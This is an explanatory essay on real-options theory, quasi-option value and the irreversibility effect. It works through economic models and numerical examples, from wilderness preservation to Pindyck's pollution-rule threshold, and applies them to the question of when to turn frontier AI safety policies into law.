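# When to regulate under irreversibility: real options, quasi-option value and frontier AI safety rules

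## Why can waiting for information be worth something?

The economics of irreversible decisions studies when to take a step that can't be undone, given that information about its consequences is still arriving. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, began this work by studying public projects that destroy natural land. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, set out a similar theory for companies deciding when to invest. Economists have since applied these ideas to regulation, where a government can adopt a rule today or keep the right to adopt it later. Such a right, without an obligation to use it, is a real option.

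A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Several of the companies that train such models follow frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, to tests and safeguards. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Codification means turning such a voluntary practice into a legal duty, and a legislature must choose whether to do this now or later. If it acts now, companies may spend money they can never recover on guarding against a danger that turns out to be small, but if it waits, a harm may occur first that no later law can repair.

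### Expected value, present value and sunk cost

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An even chance of gaining 6 or losing 10 has an expected value of −2. Present value is what a future sum is worth today. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, 110 next year has a present value of 100.

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it later, or if undoing it would cost enough to change the choice. Irreversibility comes in degrees. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) contrasts a manufacturer who makes too many goods this month, and can make fewer next month, with one who builds too large a plant and cannot recover the money. A clear-cut forest may take centuries to return to its old state, and a geyser field that a power station has drained never will.

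A sunk cost is money that the spender cannot recover after changing plans. For a regulation, it is the part of the compliance cost that a company cannot recover if the legislature repeals the rule. If a developer spends 100 on a secure testing facility and sells it for 30 after repeal, its sunk cost is 70.

Waiting has value, even for a decision-maker who is not risk-averse, because they can act differently once the information arrives. The decision-maker in these models usually just maximises expected value, and Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, stress that their results do not depend on risk aversion.

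### The wilderness problem

Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would have cut through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their expected values will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Arrow and Fisher reached the same conclusion about developing wild land. Michael Hanemann later put the argument in cleaner notation, which Fisher and Hanemann use.

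A planner controls a tract of wild land for two periods. Development in the first period locks in development in the second. The planner knows the benefits of the first period, written B₁, but the benefits of the second, B₂, depend on an unknown θ: the worth, say, of some plant that grows only there. Because benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, the best choice is always all of the tract (1) or none of it (0). That leaves three values to compare:

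- Develop now: V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1,θ)]
- Preserve now and choose blind later: V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}
- Preserve now and choose informed later: V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}]

E is the expected value, and max is the larger of the two amounts in the braces. The blind and informed formulas differ only in the order of these two operations. A blind planner averages over the possible states of the world and then picks one use of the land for all of them, while an informed planner picks the better use in each state and then averages. Choosing state by state can never do worse than choosing once for all states (a case of Jensen's inequality), so V̂(0) is at least as large as V\*(0). The difference between them is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the choice must be made.

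In a hypothetical example, with all figures in present values, developing now yields 3 today and then, with equal odds, a gain of 6 or a loss of 10 in the second period. Preserving yields 0 in both periods. A planner who preserves now can still develop in the second period, with the same gain of 6 or loss of 10, but forgoes today's 3.

| Course | If development turns out well | If it turns out badly | Expected value |
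|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 1 |
| Preserve, then decide blind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preserve, then decide informed | 6 | 0 | 3 |

In the middle row, the blind planner never develops, because development in the second period has an expected value of −2. The informed planner develops only in the good state, gaining 6 half the time, for an expected value of 3. Quasi-option value is therefore 3 − 0 = 3. A planner who expects no news develops now, because developing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. If the planner knows that news is coming, waiting is worth 3, so the planner waits even though developing now has a positive expected value.

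Quasi-option value can also be measured by how much it raises the gain today needed to justify development. Without news, the planner should develop if today's gain exceeds 2, the expected later loss. With news on the way, today's gain must exceed 5. The difference of 3 is the same quasi-option value as before. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, discusses this interpretation as a "shadow tax", a charge on immediate development just large enough to lead a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. He shows that the tax and the change in net benefits are equal when the planner must develop all of the land or none of it, but differ when the planner can develop any fraction.

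Fisher and Hanemann applied the formula to a partly real case. Botanists had found a perennial wild relative of corn in the Sierra de Manantlán, in Jalisco, Mexico. Farmers must replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial hybrid could be worth billions of dollars. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any such benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would pay, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. Although the odds strongly favoured development, the option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should develop only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that sum, whereas a planner who ignored the possibility of learning would develop for any immediate advantage.

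The inputs are guesses, as Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge, and the correction may be small in practice. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002). They found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

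### Uncertainty, learning and the chance to delay

Irreversibility alone gives no reason to wait. The OECD chapter lists uncertainty and the opportunity to learn as the other necessary conditions, and the planner must also be free to delay the decision. Removing the conditions one at a time from the wilderness example shows why each is needed.

Waiting has no value if the planner already knows how development will turn out. If it will turn out well, developing now brings 9 and developing later brings only 6, so waiting loses 3. If it will turn out badly, the planner never develops.

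Suppose instead that the uncertainty remains but no news will come. Preserving is then worth 0 and developing now is worth 1. Usually, the truth may or may not emerge in time. If it emerges with probability q, preserving is worth 3q, so waiting beats developing now only when q is above one third, and a vague hope that the science will improve is not enough to show that.

If the planner cannot delay, because the offer for the land lapses tonight, the choice is now or never, and again 1 beats 0.

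Finally, suppose the planner could undo development. If restoration is free, the planner should develop at once, collect the 3, and restore the land if the news is bad. This is worth 3 + 3 = 6, twice as much as waiting. If restoration costs c, the value falls to 6 − c/2, which is less than the 3 from waiting once c exceeds 6. In this example, that threshold determines whether development counts as irreversible. The planner should still develop at once if restoration costs 5 but should wait if it costs 7, even though restoration is physically possible in both cases.

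The example also assumes that the news will arrive whether or not the planner develops the land, an assumption Fisher and Hanemann call "very important". This seems reasonable for wild plants, since researchers discover a plant's medicinal properties by studying it, not by developing its habitat. If development were the only source of information, preserving the land would bring no news and the quasi-option value would be zero. It is far less clear whether the assumption suits AI, where people learn much of what they know about a model's dangers by building and using it.

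### Quasi-option value and the value of waiting

Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of waiting, which differs slightly from quasi-option value. It is the value of the best plan when the investor may act now or later with more information, minus the value of the best plan when the investor must act now or never. In the wilderness example, the best flexible plan is worth 3 and the best now-or-never plan is worth 1, so the value of waiting is 2, while the quasi-option value is 3.

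The missing 1 is the loss from delay alone. A planner who delays and learns nothing gives up a project worth 1 and ends with 0. A planner who delays and learns also loses this 1 but gains the 3 that the information is worth, for a net gain of 2. Quasi-option value excludes this loss because it compares two planners who have both already decided to preserve.

Economists took some time to agree on this. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, mistakenly argued that the two concepts were formally equivalent. He wanted equivalence because it would give environmental economists a "license" to borrow results from the much larger literature on investment and financial options. In his proof, he wrote both of Dixit and Pindyck's quantities in the notation of the wilderness model, subtracted one from the other, and treated everything except the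 second-period terms as cancelling out. That last step fails in the wilderness example because the planner makes a different first-period choice under each plan. The planner preserves under the flexible plan, which is worth 3, and develops under the inflexible plan, which is worth 1, so today's gain of 3 enters only one of the two values.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's claim and split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the two components used above, the value of new information and the value of postponement irrespective of uncertainty. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, had already drawn a related distinction. He showed that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole because it is conditional on preserving the land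 in the first period. In the wilderness example, information is worth 3 to a planner committed to preserving the land, but only 2 to one who would otherwise have developed it, because that planner already had a project worth 1.

Fisher was right in some cases. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) points out that the two measures can coincide when a planner who expects no news would preserve anyway. If today's gain is cut from 3 to 1, developing now is worth −1 and both measures equal 3. The measures differ when a planner who expects no news would develop now but one who expects news would wait. This case matters most for policy because the prospect of learning changes the decision. Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*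 (2015).

That paper also works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal odds. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and then building regardless of the price is worth 545, and waiting and building only if the price has risen is worth 773. The quasi-option value is the difference between 773 and 545, which is about 227 when calculated from unrounded figures. The value of waiting is 773 less 600, or 173. It is lower than the quasi-option value because it includes the loss of about 55 from delaying the factory by a year.

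*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains that an investor should postpone a project when its quasi-option value and simple option value together exceed the net present value of acting now. The simple option value is the value of still being able to build next year even if no news arrives. In the investor's case it is 545. Adding the quasi-option value of 227 gives 772, which exceeds the project's 600, so the investor should wait. Comparing 227 alone with 600 would wrongly favor building at once. In the wilderness example, the simple option value is zero because a planner who learned nothing would not develop later, so it is enough to compare the quasi-option value of 3 with the net present value of 1.

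The opposite mistake, waiting just because information would be useful, is probably more tempting in politics. If today's gain from development rises to 7, acting now is worth 5 and waiting for news is still worth 3, so the planner should go ahead. The quasi-option value remains 3, because information would still be useful to anyone who did wait, but the value of waiting has dropped to zero. Even if we will know more next year, it does not follow that next year is the better time to decide. Traeger finds the Dixit-Pindyck measure the more direct guide to whether to wait, but he prefers quasi-option value, together with its companion, for seeing what the trade-off consists of.

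### Regulation as the irreversible act

In the environmental models, protection is the flexible choice. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park, which could drive power stations. If Congress protects the geysers for visitors, it can still allow power stations later, "since legislation can be repealed if necessary", but no later Congress could bring back Old Faithful once power stations had drawn off the hot water. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, apply the idea to pollution, where the irreversible step is failing to act. A society that controls pollution needlessly can resume polluting, but later controls cannot restore a lake that has passed the point of recovery.

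Repealing a law, however, does not refund what people spent to obey it. Fisher and Hanemann's own example of pollution control is a treatment plant, and most of the cost of building one is sunk. The OECD chapter likewise identifies two irreversibilities in climate policy, the unrecoverable costs of action and the warming itself. When protection has sunk costs, the reasons given above for waiting before bulldozing also apply to passing a law.

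The wilderness table also describes a regulatory decision if "develop" is relabelled "adopt the rule". Suppose that the rule brings a net gain of 3 in its first period. Afterwards it brings a net gain of 6 if the technology proves dangerous or a net loss of 10 if it proves safe, because the costs continue and repeal recovers none of them. If the two outcomes are equally likely, adopting now is worth 1 and waiting for the evidence is worth 3, so the legislature should wait. Ordinary people appear to reason in this way too. The OECD chapter describes a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which Corrigan and colleagues (2008) estimated how much compensation people would want for committing to the improvement immediately instead of taking another year to learn what it was worth to them. It was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay. The figure is rough because there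 were only 158 respondents, but it suggests that people can see value in delaying even a protective measure.

The relabelled example favours waiting by assuming that a rule adopted late works as well as one adopted early. Wild land stays as it is while the planner waits, but an unregulated technology may do damage in the meantime or spread beyond the reach of a later law. If delay reduced the gain from a later rule from 6 to less than 2, waiting would be worth less than 1 and the legislature should adopt the rule now.

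In Fisher and Hanemann's pollution model, option value is the value of information after controlling pollution minus its value after leaving pollution uncontrolled. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for early control if this difference is positive and weakens it if negative. If a legislature adopts a frontier AI rule now, later information is useful to the extent that the legislature can still loosen or repeal the rule and companies can recover what they spent complying. If it waits, later information is useful to the extent that a late rule can still prevent the harm.

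## When does the prospect of learning call for more caution now?

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved that a planner who expects to learn more should hold back from irreversible steps today when the choice is to develop all of a tract of land or none of it. People often cite this result as a general rule. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, ask whether the rule holds when the planner can choose any amount of development and benefits do not rise in proportion to it. It often does, but in some plausible cases, including some models of climate change, the prospect of learning is a reason for less caution now.

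### The irreversibility effect

The rule compares two planners who hold the same beliefs today and differ only in how much they will learn before their second decision. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) used the statistician David Blackwell's definition of "more informative". One signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with it. A forecast that distinguishes rain, snow and sun is more informative than one that merges rain and snow into "wet".

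The irreversibility effect holds if the planner who will learn more makes a first choice at least as flexible as the other planner's. Let x̂ be the first choice that leaves the most freedom later, x\* the best first choice with the more informative signal, and x\*\* the best one with the less informative signal. Narain and colleagues write the effect as

|x\* − x̂| ≤ |x\*\* − x̂|

If x is the share of a forest that a planner clears, and nobody can regrow it, then x̂ is 0 and the condition becomes x\* ≤ x\*\*. The effect means only that the planner who expects to learn more clears no more than the other, so both may still clear most of the forest.

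### All-or-nothing choices

Epstein's proof for this case is short. Flooding a valley for a reservoir leaves nothing to decide later, so its expected value, W(1), is the same however much the planner will learn. Leaving the valley dry keeps both uses open, so its expected value, W(0), can only rise with a better signal. If a planner with the poorer signal prefers to leave the valley dry, then

W(0 with the better signal) ≥ W(0 with the poorer signal) ≥ W(1)

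and a planner with the better signal will leave it dry too. This covers Arrow and Fisher's case, in which the payoffs of the two periods simply add up, though the proof does not need them to. It does need the irreversible act to leave nothing to decide.

A hypothetical example shows what happens otherwise. Letting a factory discharge waste into a lake brings a gain of 5 this year, while banning the discharge is worth 0. If the discharge is allowed, next year the government can either clean up the waste for 8 or leave it in the lake, where it is equally likely to do damage of 20 or none.

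| What the government will learn by next year | Ban the discharge | Allow the discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Whether the waste is harmful | 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

A government that expects no news would clean up in any case, since 8 is less than the expected damage of 10, so it should ban the discharge. One that expects news would clean up only half the time, at an average cost of 4, so it should allow the discharge. The prospect of learning makes the government less cautious because the information is useful only for deciding whether to clean up a polluted lake.

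Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, found a similar problem for land that a planner can restore at a constant cost per unit. The option to restore the land caps the loss from developing too much, so better information can justify either more or less development today, depending on the case.

### Choices of degree

In another of Epstein's models, a planner can pave any part of a stretch of farmland for highways, now or later, but cannot turn highway back into farmland. Let x be the farmland left after the first period, and let ξ be the planner's beliefs once the signal has arrived. J(x, ξ) is the best second-period payoff that the planner can then expect. The slope of J with respect to x is the later value of having left one more hectare unpaved:

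J′(x, ξ) = max{0, Σᵢ ξᵢ v′(x, zᵢ)}

The zᵢ are the possible states of the world, the ξᵢ are their probabilities, and v′ is the extra benefit in each state if the hectare is farmland instead of highway. If the sum is negative, the planner will pave the hectare in the second period, so having kept it as farmland is worth nothing.

Suppose the hectare will later be worth 4 more as farmland than paved if food turns out to be scarce, and 6 less if food is plentiful, with equal odds. Farmland is then worse by 1 on average, so a planner who will learn nothing will pave the hectare later anyway and gains nothing later by leaving it unpaved today. A planner who will learn whether food is scarce before deciding can keep the farmland only if it is, which is worth 2 on average. This planner therefore has more reason to leave the hectare unpaved today.

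Epstein's theorem generalises this. Better information spreads the planner's later beliefs further apart, and the average of a convex function rises when its inputs spread out. Better information therefore raises the best x if J′ is convex in ξ and lowers it if J′ is concave. If J′ is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signals. The farmland formula is convex because it takes the larger of two amounts, each linear in ξ, so the irreversibility effect holds. This result assumes that the total payoff is the sum of the two periods' payoffs, and that today's paving affects tomorrow's payoff only by limiting tomorrow's choice.

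### Bad news and good news

The possible loss of 6 did not affect the farmland result, because an informed planner avoids it by paving later. Only scarcity, the outcome in which the planner would regret having paved, gives a reason to wait. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in a 1983 article on business investment, and Dixit and Pindyck adopted it in their book.

To see the principle in symbols, suppose that acting now brings g at once and then either a gain of G, with probability p, or a loss of L. Acting now is worth g + pG − (1 − p)L. Waiting, and then acting only on good news, is worth pG. Acting now is therefore better only if

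g > (1 − p)L

and G has dropped out. The planner in the wilderness example waits because 3 is less than half of 10, and would still wait if the good outcome were worth 600 instead of 6. G drops out only if someone who acts late gains as much as someone who acts early. If delay forfeits part of G, the size of the good outcome matters again.

The principle also determines which news matters. Epstein showed that if either of two messages would make the planner regret having paved, merging them into one has no effect on today's choice. For example, a forecast that separates a severe food shortage from a mild one is no reason to pave less today if the planner would want to keep all the remaining farmland in either case.

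For pollution-control equipment, the irreversibility effect calls for less protection today. Epstein considered a company that can order machinery cheaply now or at a higher price later, when it knows more about the market. The better its later information will be, the less it should order now. The same reasoning applies to machinery that controls pollution, because waiting to buy it is the flexible choice. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, credit Charles Kolstad with raising this kind of irreversibility in climate policy.

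Suppose a filter has an unrecoverable cost of 10 and prevents expected damage of 2 in its first year. After that, it prevents damage of 30 if the pollutant is harmful and nothing if it is harmless, with equal odds. Installing it now is worth −10 + 2 + 15 = 7. Waiting a year to find out, and installing it only if the pollutant is harmful, is worth half of 20, or 10, so the government should wait. Waiting gives up the 2 gained in the first year but avoids an even chance of wasting 10, so it would still be better if the later damage were 300. This is the "good news principle", under which the case against buying the filter today rests on the chance that the pollutant is harmless.

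If a year of pollution also does lasting damage, the bad news affects the decision too. With permanent damage of 8 in the harmful case, installing the filter now is worth 7 + 4 = 11, compared with 10 for waiting. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calls the permanent damage that early action avoids a "sunk benefit", by analogy with the policy's sunk cost. Ignoring sunk costs biases cost-benefit analysis towards adopting a policy, and ignoring sunk benefits biases it against adoption.

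### Harm that accumulates

Someone who saves more today has more freedom later, but the prospect of better information about investment returns may lead them to save less. They expect to invest more wisely and be better off, so they can afford to spend more now. Epstein found that the effect on saving depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to a person as they grow richer. The prospect of information raises saving if γ is below 1, lowers it if γ is above 1, and has no effect if γ equals 1.

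Gollier and colleagues found the same dividing line for a product that may turn out to be toxic. Society consumes c₁ now and c₂ later, a fraction δ of the first amount remains in the environment, and each unit present does uncertain damage x. Society chooses c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + E[max over c₂ of E v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]

where u and v are the utilities of the two periods, and the inner expectation uses whatever scientists have learned by then. Unlike paving in Epstein's model, consumption today directly changes the payoff tomorrow.

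Better information then has two opposing effects. Society can match its later consumption to the true risk, which makes it richer on average and so more willing to consume now. But later consumption will also swing with the news, which makes the future less predictable and gives a prudent society a reason to hold back. Gollier and colleagues measure the strength of the first effect by absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and of the second by absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, they show that better information lowers consumption today if and only if

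P ≥ 2A

With constant relative risk aversion γ and wealth w, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition is demanding and holds only when γ is at most 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and explaining why shares have returned so much more than bonds would require a value of about 30.

Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption in the second period, so that society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their simulations with γ = 0.5, moving from no information to the best signal they tried cuts early consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint and from 10 to below 2 with it. At γ = 1, information has no effect on early consumption until it is good enough for the constraint to bind, and then consumption falls. At γ = 2, better information raises early consumption without the constraint, but with it,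 better information lowers consumption slightly over one range and raises it over another.

Whether the constraint binds is also central to climate policy. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle whether the prospect of learning calls for lower or higher emissions now. They then showed that it calls for lower emissions if the constraint already binds without learning. Suppose that a country expecting no news would emit nothing in the second period and would remove gas from the air if it could. For the same emissions today, a country expecting news would emit at least as much later, because its emissions cannot fall below zero either. It would then have at least as much gas in the air, and each further tonne does more damage when there is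 more gas already there, so it should emit less now.

Gollier and colleagues think a society is unlikely ever to want negative emissions, in which case the constraint ruling them out would rarely bind. Ulph and Ulph added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, a country expecting better information should cut emissions less today.

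### How common are the exceptions?

Narain and colleagues think that economists have exaggerated the exceptions. One of their targets is a 1984 paper by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who studied choices of degree whose payoffs add up over time. Freixas and Laffont proved that the irreversibility effect holds if the total payoff is strictly quasi-concave in the first choice, which roughly means that it has a single peak. They also gave an example with wave-shaped benefits in which both this condition and the effect fail. When Narain and colleagues changed part of one benefit function in that example, the condition still failed but the effect returned, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

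They make the same objection to Gollier and colleagues' condition, but this disagreement is mostly about the word "necessary". Gollier and colleagues ask what guarantees that *any* improvement in information will reduce consumption today. If their condition fails, some improvements will raise consumption, but others may still lower it.

Narain and colleagues also dispute what counts as flexible. In Epstein's last model, a company buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information can lead it to buy either more machines or fewer. Buying more contradicts the effect only if having fewer machines always leaves the company more flexible. Narain and colleagues reject that assumption, so they define the effect by distance from the most flexible choice and conclude that it holds in this case.

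In *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* (2004), the same economists accept that the effect fails when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (the willingness to shift consumption between periods) is low. In Epstein's saving model this elasticity is 1/γ, so it is low when γ is high. Both sides therefore expect the effect to fail for societies that strongly prefer steady consumption.

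### The precautionary principle

Under the Rio Declaration's well-known 1992 version of the precautionary principle, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The irreversibility effect gives this principle some support. If the damage is permanent, protection is easy to lift, and the science will improve whatever the government does, then the prospect of learning is a reason to protect more than today's best estimates would justify.

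A large enough gain today can still justify going ahead despite a harm that might be irreversible, so the irreversibility effect does not show that a government should prevent every such harm. It also does not mean that greater uncertainty always calls for greater caution. The theorem is about how much people will learn, and Epstein found no general relationship between the effects of faster learning and those of less initial uncertainty. Gollier and Treich accept that preserving flexibility under uncertainty fits the irreversibility effect, but they consider it weakly grounded as general advice because other effects, such as the wish to save more for an uncertain future, also influence the decision. In *Precautionary principle*, they add that interested parties can exploit scientific doubt, for instance to justify protectionism.

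The prospect of learning is also a weaker reason for caution now when protection has sunk costs of its own. Better information would then help avoid both wasted spending and permanent damage, so deciding when to act also requires estimates of how likely and how large each loss would be.

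## How does a real-options model set the date of a regulation?

The decision-makers in the examples so far could act now or at one later time. A government can adopt a regulation on any day, so it chooses between adopting it today, at any later date, or never. This is an optimal stopping problem. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, published in a journal in 2000) solves it for a rule that ends the emissions of a pollutant. The solution is a threshold level of estimated harm, and the government adopts the rule on the first day the estimate reaches that threshold.

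### The pollutant and the rule

Let M be the stock of a pollutant in tons, such as the carbon dioxide in the air. Factories emit E tons a year. A share β of this enters the stock, and the stock decays at a rate δ:

dM/dt = βE − δM

If δ is zero, the pollution is permanent. The higher δ is, the more reversible the damage.

Each ton in the stock does harm worth θ dollars a year, so the total harm is θM a year. The government knows today's θ but not its future values. Better farming methods might lower it, for example, and population growth might raise it. Pindyck assumes that θ follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random path often used for share prices:

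dθ = αθ dt + σθ dz

Here α is the expected growth rate of θ, σ is its volatility, and dz is a random shock that averages zero. If α is 0 and σ is 0.2, the best forecast of θ is always its current value, but θ will rise or fall by more than 20 per cent in about one year out of three.

In the wilderness example, a single piece of news resolved the uncertainty. In this model, the government sees the current value of θ each day, but the future stays as uncertain as before. Pindyck defends this assumption by pointing to global warming, acid rain and species extinction, where he saw little evidence that the uncertainty would ever go away.

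The rule permanently cuts emissions to zero at a sunk cost of K = kE, where k is the cost of ending one ton of yearly emissions. Companies may spend this money over many years, but adopting the rule commits them to all of it, so K is the present value of all that spending.

### The ordinary cost-benefit threshold

Consider first a government that must adopt the rule today or never. A ton added to the stock does harm of θ in the first year. After that, decay shrinks the ton at rate δ, the harm per ton grows at rate α, and the government discounts the future at an interest rate r. The present value of the harm is θ/(r + δ − α). Ending one ton of yearly emissions keeps β tons out of the stock every year for ever, which is worth

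βθ / [(r − α)(r + δ − α)]

provided that r is greater than α. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the rule if this exceeds k, or in other words if θ exceeds

k(r − α)(r + δ − α)/β

In Pindyck's numerical example, r is 0.04, δ is 0.02, α is 0 and β is 1. Emissions are 300,000 tons a year and k is $6,667, so K is $2 billion. The ordinary threshold is therefore 6,667 × 0.04 × 0.06, or $16 a ton. The current θ is $20 a ton, so the rule would prevent harm worth $2.5 billion, for a net benefit of $0.5 billion. A government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would adopt it at once.

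### Adding the option to wait

To allow for delay, Pindyck writes one value function for society before adoption, Wᴺ, and another for society after it, Wᴬ. Each is the present value of everything that follows if the government acts at the best time:

- Before adoption: Wᴺ = Aθ^γ − θM/(r + δ − α) − βEθ/[(r − α)(r + δ − α)]
- After adoption: Wᴬ = −θM/(r + δ − α)

After adoption, the only remaining harm comes from pollution already in the environment. Before adoption, society also faces the harm from emitting E tons a year forever, but it holds an option to stop, worth Aθ^γ. The harm from existing pollution is the same in both lines and cancels out, so the threshold does not depend on how much pollution there already is.

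An unused option pays no income, so its expected growth must match the interest rate. For an option worth Aθ^γ, this requires

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ = r

The exponent γ is the equation's positive solution, which is greater than 1 when r exceeds α. With Pindyck's numbers, the equation becomes 0.02γ(γ − 1) = 0.04, so γ is 2.

Two conditions then determine the constant A and the threshold θ\*. To shorten them, let B stand for βE/[(r − α)(r + δ − α)], the benefit of the rule per dollar of θ.

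The first condition is value matching, Wᴺ = Wᴬ − K. At the threshold, keeping the option must be worth exactly as much as giving it up and receiving the benefits of the rule minus its cost:

Aθ\*^γ = Bθ\* − K

The second is smooth pasting. As θ changes, the two sides must also rise at the same rate:

γAθ\*^(γ−1) = B

If the two curves met at an angle instead, a slightly different threshold would give society a higher value.

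Multiplying the second condition by θ\*/γ shows that the option is worth Bθ\*/γ at the threshold. Putting this into the first condition gives Bθ\*/γ = Bθ\* − K, and therefore

θ\* = [γ/(γ − 1)] · k(r − α)(r + δ − α)/β

The part after the dot is the ordinary threshold, and γ/(γ − 1) is the multiple by which the chance to wait raises it. In the example, α is zero, so the whole multiple comes from uncertainty. If α were positive, the multiple would exceed 1 even without uncertainty, because a government that expects harm to grow can save interest on K by adopting a little later. With γ at 2, the multiple is also 2 and the threshold is $32. At today's $20, ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore favors adopting now, while the real-options model favors waiting.

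### What the wait is worth

We can check the threshold by comparing plans that each say "adopt when θ first reaches this level". In this model, if θ is $20 today, a dollar received on the day θ first reaches a higher level x is worth (20/x)^γ dollars today. The discount is steep because that day may be decades away or may never come.

| Adopt when θ reaches | Net benefit on that day ($ billion) | Value today of $1 on that day | Value of the plan today ($ billion) |
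|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (now) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $25 | 1.13 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| $32 | 2.00 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| $40 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $64 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The best plan is worth $0.78 billion and adopting now is worth $0.5 billion, so the value of waiting is $0.28 billion. The government does not need to find the threshold exactly, because adopting at $25 or $40 is nearly as good. Even waiting for a threshold twice as high as the best one is better than adopting today.

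At $20 a ton, a year's emissions do harm with a present value of $100 million, while delaying the rule by a year saves only $80 million in interest on K. The government accepts this net loss of $20 million a year to avoid having spent $2 billion if θ later falls. Under these assumptions, the chance that θ reaches $32 is about 35 per cent within ten years and 51 per cent within thirty. In 37.5 per cent of cases θ never reaches $32, so the government never adopts the rule, even though it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today.

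### Volatility, interest and permanent damage

The threshold rises steeply with volatility. Pindyck calculated it for four values of σ, and dividing by $16 gives the multiple:

| Volatility σ | Threshold θ\* | Multiple of the ordinary threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $32.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | $59.71 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | $101.47 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | $158.38 | 9.9 |

He notes that economists argue mostly about the interest rate. Raising r by 0.01 changes the threshold by about the same percentage as raising σ by 0.1. But plausible interest rates for climate policy lie between 0.02 and 0.05, while plausible values of σ cover a much wider range. Most conventional studies implicitly set σ to zero.

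This is a good argument for taking volatility seriously, but it makes the decision depend on σ, which is hard to measure for any new hazard. At $20 a ton, the government should wait if σ is above about 0.063 and adopt the rule if it is below. An opponent of regulation can therefore justify almost any delay by claiming that σ is high.

If damage is permanent (δ = 0), the ordinary threshold falls from $16 to about $10.7 and the real-options threshold from $32 to about $21.3. The real-options threshold is still twice the ordinary one, because δ does not appear in the equation for γ. In this model, an analyst who uses the right δ has already counted the full sunk benefit of preventing lasting damage, so permanence is no further reason to act early. Today's $20 is just below the real-options threshold, so the government should still wait.

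Permanence can change the decision when the government has fewer chances to act. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, used the same figures but allowed adoption only now or in ten years, when θ will be either $10 or $30 with equal odds. Adopting now has an opportunity cost of $1.330 billion, the expected saving from delaying and perhaps never spending K. It has an opportunity benefit of $1.243 billion, the expected harm that delay would cause. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion. If δ is 0.01 instead of 0.02, the opportunity benefit rises to $1.492 billion and the government should adopt now.

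With the same δ of 0.01, the model with a free choice of date gives a threshold of about $26.7, so the government should wait. One reason for the difference is that a government free to act on any day can stop waiting as soon as θ reaches the threshold, while a government that waits in the other model must accept ten years of emissions whatever happens to θ. Regulators who can revisit a question only once a decade therefore have less reason to delay.

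### Partial and gradual cuts

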